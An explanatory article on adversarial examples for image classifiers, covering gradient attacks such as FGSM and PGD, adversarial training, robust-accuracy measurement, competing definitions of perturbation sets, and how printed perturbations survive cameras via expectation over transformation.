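# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers to physical and stylistic changes: what counts as a perturbation and how robustness claims are tested

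## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to be robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "ostrich". An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make the classifier err. The attacker usually starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes it in a way that wouldn't alter how a person labels it. This change, called a perturbation, may be noise too faint to notice, a sticker on a road sign, or a new colour scheme or artistic style. A classifier is robust to a stated set of perturbations to the extent that it still labels pictures correctly whichever one the attacker picks.

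Adversarial examples are older than modern image recognition. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004. Images became the main test bed after 2013, partly because a picture is a list of numbers that an attacker can change very slightly.

### Scores, loss and gradient

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. A neural network passes the numbers through layers of arithmetic, governed by adjustable weights, and produces one score per class. The answer is the class with the highest score, which Modas (2022), in *Robustness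 and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes as

F(x) = argmax_k f_k(x)

where x is the image and f_k(x) is the score for class k.

Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong a network with weights θ is on a picture x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the network's scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

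A gradient is a list of slopes. During training, the computer calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the image. These slopes form the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). If the slope for one pixel's red value is +2, raising that value by a tiny amount h raises the loss by about 2h. If the slope is negative, lowering the value raises the loss. One backward pass through the network gives all 3,072 slopes.

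Ordinary training does nothing to prevent adversarial examples. It minimises the average loss on pictures drawn from some distribution, and an attacker's picture is not drawn from that distribution. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) conclude in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that adversarial examples should not really surprise anyone, because people expected a property that they never trained for.

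### The discovery in image networks

They did surprise people in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set up a search for the smallest change r that would turn the classifier's answer on image x into a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f(x) is the classifier's label for image x, m is the number of values in the image, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The second condition keeps every value within the allowed range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimiser to keep both the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label small. On AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest, the method produced pictures that looked unchanged but that the network labelled "ostrich". They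 found such a picture for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

Random noise does far less damage than changes designed to fool the classifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Designed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

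### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks behave too much like linear functions, and that this is enough to produce adversarial examples when inputs have thousands of dimensions. An early guess had instead blamed extreme nonlinearity, which would leave pockets of error scattered around every image.

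Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the inputs, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. This limit is the budget. The best move is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is now the average size of a weight. Put in the CIFAR-10 figures: n = 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01, and a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels. Each input contributes only about 0.0003, but the total is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96.

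If the signs are instead chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in score is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017. This perturbation is as large at every pixel as the deliberately chosen one, but it typically has about 1/55 of the effect. If the classifier answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, and a picture scores 0.5, the deliberately chosen perturbation is more than enough to flip the answer. A random one would have to lower the score by almost 30 standard deviations to do the same.

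The ratio between the two is √n, so it grows with resolution. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in ImageNet work, it is nearly 390. More generally, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than chosen noise by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, when the size of the noise is measured as Euclidean length.

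Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, they attributed the problem to classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In their example, each image contains one vertical or horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can score perfectly by adding up the brightness, but an invisible change in brightness then defeats it. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's orientation, so an attacker has to alter the line visibly to change its answer. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy, so it is impossible to tell from accuracy alone which one is fragile.

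Real networks are not linear, and neither account fully explains them. The linear picture does predict that a very crude attack should work.

### The one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in the place of the weights. Near the starting image the loss behaves roughly like a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes, so the best move within the budget follows the sign of each slope:

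x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient, then moves every value in the image up or down by exactly ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white.

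### Projected gradient descent

A single step relies on the slopes at the starting image holding good across the whole region that the attacker may use. In a deep network they often do not. The natural fix is to take many short steps and recompute the slopes each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). It runs as follows:

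1. Start from a random point inside the allowed region around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move each value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than ε from its original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection. Values outside the legal pixel range also go back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

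In symbols, with Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack is called "descent" although it climbs the loss, because this is the same as descending the negative of the loss. A typical recent setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is enough for a pixel value to cross the whole allowed interval if the gradient keeps pointing in the same direction.

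This climb isn't guaranteed to reach the highest possible loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence covers only the networks they tried, and the attack could still fail to find adversarial examples if a defence makes the gradients uninformative.

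### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means attacking the network during training and teaching it the correct labels of the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method, weighting clean and attacked images equally and regenerating the attacks as the network changed. The error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified at least 86% of these examples, much as one would expect from the coin-toss calculation.

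Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the perturbation set, meaning all the changes open to the attacker. In the paper's experiments it held every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε, but [other definitions of the allowed change] fit the same formula. The inner maximization finds the change that most increases the loss on each image, E averages that worst loss over the data, and the outer minimization looks for weights that make the average small. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the results. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst point for this update. Its conditions do not strictly hold for deep networks, but the adversarial loss still falls steadily.

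Robustness depends on the attack used during training. With large perturbation budgets, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce, but showed no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% for the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used.

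### Robust accuracy

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. The leaderboard's limits on the change to any one pixel value are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

Nobody can check every perturbation, and computing the exact figure is intractable in general. So researchers run an attack and count the images that survive. The count is an upper estimate, because a better attack might have broken some of the survivors. Results that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8/255, show how much this matters:

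| Attack | Made on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row, so someone who tested it only with the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points. A proof that certifies robustness instead gives a lower bound, which is often very pessimistic.

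Papers on attacks tend to report the attack success rate instead. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the two figures add up to 100% only when the model has perfect clean accuracy. In the 20-step row above, the network gets 54.2% of images wrong, but it already got 12.7% wrong without an attack. The attack succeeded on roughly 48% of the images that the network first labelled correctly.

Robust accuracy has improved slowly since 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget against AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was by then close to 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets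 such as CIFAR-100.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss on the correct one. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, as with the ostriches, so the attacker lowers the loss on that label. Targeted attacks are harder, but they can be more informative on a dataset with many similar classes, where an untargeted attack may succeed by getting one breed of dog labeled as another.

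Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradients, as every method so far has assumed. Few real attackers have this much access, but NIST explains that testing this way measures a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the scores change. If they contain only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two classes, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights, gray-box attacks.

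### Two meanings of "transfer"

A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the resulting examples also fool the real target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that this approach, called cross-model transfer, can work. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for one network, with their perturbations scaled up to a fixed size, caused a 98% error rate on a network with a different architecture trained on the same half and 43% on a network trained on the other half. Random noise of that size caused under 3%. Transfer is far from automatic, however. The last row of the table shows that examples made on an ordinarily trained copy caused few additional errors in the adversarially trained network.

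The literature also uses "transfer" in a different sense, for whether a defence against one kind of attack also works against another. "Carry-over of robustness" is a less confusing name for this. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, including pixel noise and elastic warping of the image, and tested each network against all five. Training against strong warps generally raised accuracy on strongly warped images and lowered it against every other kind of attack.

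## What counts as a perturbation?

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation set S, the altered images from which the attacker may choose. Ideally, S would contain only the altered versions of an image that people still label the same way, and all of them. Nobody can specify that set exactly, so researchers use approximations that a computer can check: a limit on the change in pixel values, a list of permitted transformations, or a limit on a distance that a neural network computes. Each approximation excludes some harmless changes and can include changes that alter what the image shows.

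### Norm balls

The usual stand-in is a norm ball, which contains every image within a distance ε of the original image x:

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The subscript p says how to measure the distance. Write δ for the change x′ − x, and δᵢ for the change to the i-th value in the image. The four common choices are:

- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
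- L1 is the total change, Σ |δᵢ|.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all. It is not strictly a norm, and some papers count pixels instead of colour values.

These measures disagree sharply about which changes are small. Take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
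| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |
| A vertical black-and-white edge moves sideways by one pixel | 1 | 9.80 | 96 | 96 |

The first change is faint noise, the second is a white dot, and the third is a shifted edge that few people would notice. The noise and the dot are practically the same size under L2, while the noise and the shifted edge are practically the same size under L1.

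Moving the edge by one pixel turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white. The L∞ distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, which is about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and about 64 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Photographs rarely have edges this sharp, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that a one-pixel shift is a large change to most images under any Lp norm.

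Raising the budget doesn't solve the problem, because an L2 ball large enough to contain the shift could also contain pictures of another class. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the closest two pictures from different classes were 3.61 apart in L2 in a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The moved edge is 9.80 from its original, or 2.7 times as far.

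Two changes with the same L2 norm can also have completely different effects on an image's content. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which put the new image at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. Random noise with the same norm, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible. This will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

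The distance between classes limits the perturbation budget. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, the balls of radius d/2 around them meet, so no classifier can be correct everywhere in both. Risse and colleagues found that d, measured in L∞, was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. The limits are therefore 0.44, 0.135 and 0.035. A budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST but impossible for the traffic signs, where even 8/255 (about 0.031) is only slightly below the limit.

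They knew of no stated reasons for the customary budgets, although the choice of budget can change which defence looks best. On small CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 1/255, adversarial training had a robust error of 38%, against 43% for a method that trains on a provable bound. At 8/255, adversarial training had the higher error, 92% against 73%.

### Transformations with bounded parameters

A second approach lists the permitted transformations and limits how far each may go:

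S(x) = { T(x; θ) : θ ∈ Θ }

Here T is a transformation such as rotation, θ is its settings, and Θ is the range of allowed settings, for example angles from −30° to 30°. A recolouring might multiply the red, green and blue values by three separate factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The moved edge now counts as a small change, because a shift of one pixel is a small setting even though it changes the pixel values a lot.

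Some of these sets are small enough to check completely. If the attacker may shift a picture by up to three whole pixels in each direction, there are only 7 × 7 = 49 versions to test. For larger sets, researchers can often borrow methods from work on norms. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) observe in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the rotations of an image do not form an Lp ball, but that a norm can bound the parameters of the rotation instead.

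A perturbation set defined by specific transformations and limits on their settings contains only the changes its designer thought of. A classifier might withstand every rotation up to 30° and still fail on a rotation of 5° combined with faint noise. Limiting the settings also doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9.

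### Distances computed by a network

A third approach tries to measure how different two images look. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), a distance that Zhang and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. It compares what happens inside an image network when each picture passes through it:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the output of every layer. Each output is a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position.
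2. Rescale the list at each position so that its Euclidean length is 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by √(w·h), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, to adjust for the size of the layer.
4. Join all the layers into one long list, φ(x), and measure the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

The distance and the perturbation set are then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ and S(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

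Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS distance with how often people could tell altered images from the originals, and found a correlation of 0.94 across seven kinds of attack. They also found that when noise, warps and recolourings were about equally visible, their LPIPS distances were similar but their Lp distances varied widely. A single LPIPS budget can therefore cover several kinds of attack, which makes it attractive for training.

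The attacker's search becomes harder, because PGD's simple way of pulling an image back within an L∞ limit does not work for LPIPS. One of the attacks that Laidlaw and colleagues designed instead subtracts a penalty for leaving the set, and maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

If the result still lies outside the limit, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again.

LPIPS approximates how visible a change is, so it excludes visible changes that leave the label alone, such as a bright sticker on a road sign. A more basic objection is that a neural network computes the distance. Mangal and colleagues argue that an attacker could fool the classifier and the distance together with an image that looks very different but has a small measured distance, which would make any robustness proof based on that distance unsound. The correlation of 0.94 partly answers this objection, because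 two of the seven attacks searched directly for errors within an LPIPS limit. But it describes only the images those attacks produced, and does not rule out a stronger attack on the distance.

### The human standard

All three definitions try to approximate a simpler one:

S(x) = { x′ : O(x′) = O(x) }

O(x) is the label that people would give to image x. Tramèr and colleagues call O an oracle and let it return a special value for images that people cannot label. The set of images that people would give the same label as x includes versions of x with a sticker, a moved edge or any recolouring that leaves the object recognisable. An attack that may use the whole set is called unrestricted.

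O has no formula, so an attack cannot use its gradient, and a tester has to ask people about each new image. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a perfect distance would be no easier to find than a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed two images with the same label closer together than two images with different labels, anyone could classify a new image by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving it the label of the nearest one.

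### Who picks the picture?

Every formula above defines a perturbation relative to a starting image x, and most researchers assume that x is a random test image. Gilmer and colleagues describe five kinds of constraint that an attacker might face, and only two of them involve a starting image that someone else supplies.

| Constraint | Starting image | What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
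| Indistinguishable perturbation | Supplied | People cannot detect any change | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Supplied | The content survives, so a picture of one person still shows that person | Pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | The input looks real to people | Disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | The input delivers some required content | Spam image containing an advertisement |
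| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone by fooling its face recognition |

A robust accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 means that an attack defeats the classifier on about one in four random test images, so an attacker who can choose the image only has to find one of those.

The clearest case of a content-preserving perturbation is a pirated sports broadcast. A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view match without an automatic copyright filter recognising it. The pirate has to show that match, but can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. Viewers will notice, but they want the pirate to succeed and will put up with changes that don't spoil the match.

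A sticker on a stop sign fits the same category if the attacker has to use an existing sign and wants drivers to still read it as a stop sign. If the sticker must also avoid attracting attention, the sign has to look ordinary, though not untouched, because real signs pick up stickers and scratches.

Where recolouring falls in the scheme depends on the size of the change and the classifier's task. A slightly tinted image may be indistinguishable from the original. Turning a red car blue is a visible change, but it preserves the content if the label is "car". The same kind of change alters the correct answer if the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

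### Small norms and real threats

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm. Of the five constraints, this is closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, the one for which they could find no convincing real example. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one or a different picture.

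Attackers may also have easier options. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning. An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier because it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. At the accuracies Mądry and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, an attacker choosing images at random would find an error after about 8 images on average with adversarial training, compared with about 21 without it.

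Gilmer and colleagues also tried visible changes on the best MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network built to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, accuracy fell to zero. They then drew a line across each image at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the emphasis on ordinary test error. He thought it also matters how easily attackers can find errors and whether they can repeat them. The one-step attack reliably finds errors in most undefended models, even though the images it produces are a tiny fraction of all possible images. On this view, how much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only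 if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave the main reply to this criticism a year later, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They agree that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but value them because a claim of robustness within a norm ball is precise enough for a single image to refute. They also argue that a model that fails this test almost certainly lacks robustness to realistic attacks, although passing does not imply robustness to them. Mangal and colleagues likewise call Lp robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical.

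The norm ball also makes testing easier. If every image in a small ball has the same label as its centre, a tester can generate any number of new images without needing anyone to label them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so.

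A classifier that fails the test is not necessarily unsafe. A norm-bounded attacker can set every pixel value exactly, which someone with a printer and a sticker cannot do, so a classifier could fail on precisely calculated pixel noise and still resist everything its actual opponents can try. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this objection. The case for treating failure as a sign of danger is strongest where attackers can upload image files directly, since they then control the pixels. Even there, the test is fair only if every image in the ball keeps its original label.

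### When the label changes and the answer does not

If some images in the ball have a different correct label, a classifier that never changes its answer is wrong about them, and the standard test counts those errors as successes. The literature calls this an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that the true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. The more familiar error, in which the answer changes and the true label does not, is called sensitivity-based. For an original image x that the classifier f labels correctly, and an altered image x* within the budget, the two are:

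- Sensitivity error: f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x).
- Invariance error: f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and people can still label x*.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea with changes of unlimited size. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network's accuracy was ordinary for its time. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on a standard network, ResNet-152.

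A classifier that is highly robust within a norm ball can make more errors of this second kind. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe the extreme case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. No perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless. They also consider an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white, with the threshold at 0.5. A black pixel can rise by almost 0.5 without effect, so the classifier is highly robust in L∞. But the rounding also erases a grey stroke at 0.49 that a person can see clearly, so a one and a four can become identical inputs.

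Tramèr and colleagues explain why no choice of budget avoids both errors. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to x that gives it a different true label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : x + Δ has a different true label }

Because norms do not match human judgement, some harmless changes are larger than ε*. A classifier trained with a budget below ε* may still fail on those changes, while a budget above ε* trains it to keep its original prediction on an image whose label has changed. For the goldfinch photograph, a classifier robust to every L2 change of length 19 would have to classify the picture as a goldfinch even after it had been changed to show a pineapple.

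The researchers tested whether changes within the budget could alter the digit people see. They used MNIST, the only image dataset on which models had become robust at large budgets. For each digit, their program searched the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then made the original look more like that image while staying within the budget. Forty people labelled the results, and an image counted as having a new label if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on one. This happened for 21% of images with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and 37% with a budget of 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand with a budget of 0.4, and 88% of these got a new label.

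For one certified network, a mathematical proof guaranteed that no L∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer on 87% of the MNIST test images. On the 100 images the program made at this budget, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and for many of these images the original answer is no longer correct.

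Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against PGD with budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks withstood larger ordinary attacks but made more invariance errors, meaning they more often failed to give the new label when people's labels had changed. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 made more of these errors than an undefended network. A network trained at 0.2 was also more prone to them at 0.3 and above than an undefended network, whereas robustness to ordinary attacks barely extends past the training budget.

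Overly robust networks can score well on the MNIST test set because the dataset contains few of the grey, ambiguous images that lie between classes. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white. Distances between images in the dataset therefore overstate how much change is harmless, including the distance between the closest digits of different classes, which suggested that budgets up to 0.44 were safe. A tidy dataset also lets a network rely on shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives L∞ noise of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

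Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as noisy ones removed some of these shortcuts, and the networks then agreed with people more often. Networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget of 8/255 is much smaller, but some defences have aimed for 32/255. At that size, carefully chosen changes can gradually turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

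## How can a perturbation survive printing and a camera?

A pattern that someone prints and sticks on a road sign reaches the classifier only as part of a photograph. Several things change the pattern on the way:

- The printer can make only some colours, and it gets many of those slightly wrong.
- Distance shrinks the pattern in the photograph, and a sideways view distorts it.
- Lighting brightens, darkens or tints it.
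- The lens blurs fine detail, and the sensor adds random noise.
- Software compresses the photograph, crops it and resizes it to fit the classifier.

The combined effect of printing and photographing an image is a transformation t, which is different for every photograph. The classifier receives t(x′) instead of the attacker's image x′.

### Why fine noise fades

Blur, distance and resizing all average neighbouring pixels. If one camera pixel covers a block of 4 × 4 printed pixels, and the attacker has raised or lowered the value of each printed pixel by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel. The average of the 16 typically changes by only about 2/255 (8/255 divided by √16). If the attacker had changed all 16 in the same direction, the average would have changed by the full 8/255. Coarse patterns therefore survive much better than fine ones.

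Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much adversarial noise survives being printed and photographed. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, without doing anything to help the noise survive. They printed the attacked images next to clean ones on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight on. A program then straightened and cropped each picture.

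The first of their three attacks was the one-step method. The second repeated small steps, much like PGD without the random start. The third also took repeated steps, but targeted the class the network had given the lowest probability. The last column of the table gives what they call the destruction rate, the share of successful attacks that stopped working once the image was printed and photographed.

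| Attack | Budget | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| One step | 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Repeated steps | 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps | 4/255 | 12.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 4/255 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

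Each row rests on about 100 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The classifier also labeled only 64% to 80% of the clean photographs correctly. Even so, at a budget of 16/255, the order of the attacks reversed after the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest on the digital images but the weakest on the photographed printouts, while the crude one-step attack remained almost as effective as before.

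Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps make very fine adjustments between pixels, which photography disrupts. A further test supports this, and it also found that high confidence before printing did not reliably predict survival. They kept only images on which the attack had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence before printing. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the one-step attack but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for repeated steps.

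They also used a computer to apply one distortion at a time to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and repeated-step attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the attacks that used repeated steps. The averaging argument predicts this difference, since a change in brightness shifts all the pixels together and leaves the pattern intact.

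Faint noise can survive better if the attack accounts for printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of the experiment with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary one-step and PGD noise failed after printing. The researchers then computed the loss from the classifier's predictions on the printed and photographed images, and used it to adjust the file. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The same images worked poorly when given to the classifier directly as files, because the attack did not optimise for that.

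Both experiments used flat sheets of paper. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that Kurakin's printed images seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera and the lighting, distance and angle vary little.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Walking around an object changes t far more than that. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by building the whole range of conditions into the attack, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT).

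A targeted attack on a file looks for the x′ that maximises log P(c | x′), where c is the wrong label that the attacker wants and P is the probability that the classifier gives it. If the attacker knew t in advance, the natural thing to maximise would be log P(c | t(x′)). But t varies, so the attacker describes the possible conditions by a probability distribution T and maximises the average:

max over x′ of E₍ₜ∼T₎ [ log P(c | t(x′)) ] subject to E₍ₜ∼T₎ [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] ≤ ε

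The limit now applies to the average distance d between the altered and original objects as they appear to the camera, rather than to the distance between the files.

The logarithm gives higher scores to patterns that work from every view. Suppose there are two views, front and side. A pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.0001 from the side scores (−0.01 − 9.21)/2, or about −4.6. A pattern that gives it a probability of 0.5 from both views scores about −0.69, so the attack selects the second pattern.

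Nobody can compute the average over all conditions exactly. At each step the attack draws a batch of k random conditions t₁, …, tₖ and averages the slopes:

gradient ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ′ log P(c | tᵢ(x′))

Many distortions have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A determines how much each original pixel contributes to each pixel in the photograph. The slopes for x′ are Aᵀ times the slopes for the photograph. If A averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, Aᵀ gives all 16 pixels in a block the same slope, so the attack changes them together and avoids the fine noise that the camera would average away.

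For a solid object, x is the coloured texture on its surface, and t is a computer rendering of the object from some angle. Each pixel of the rendering is again a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the same calculation applies. In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the strict limit with a penalty λ on the distance, which they measured in a colour space that roughly matches human perception.

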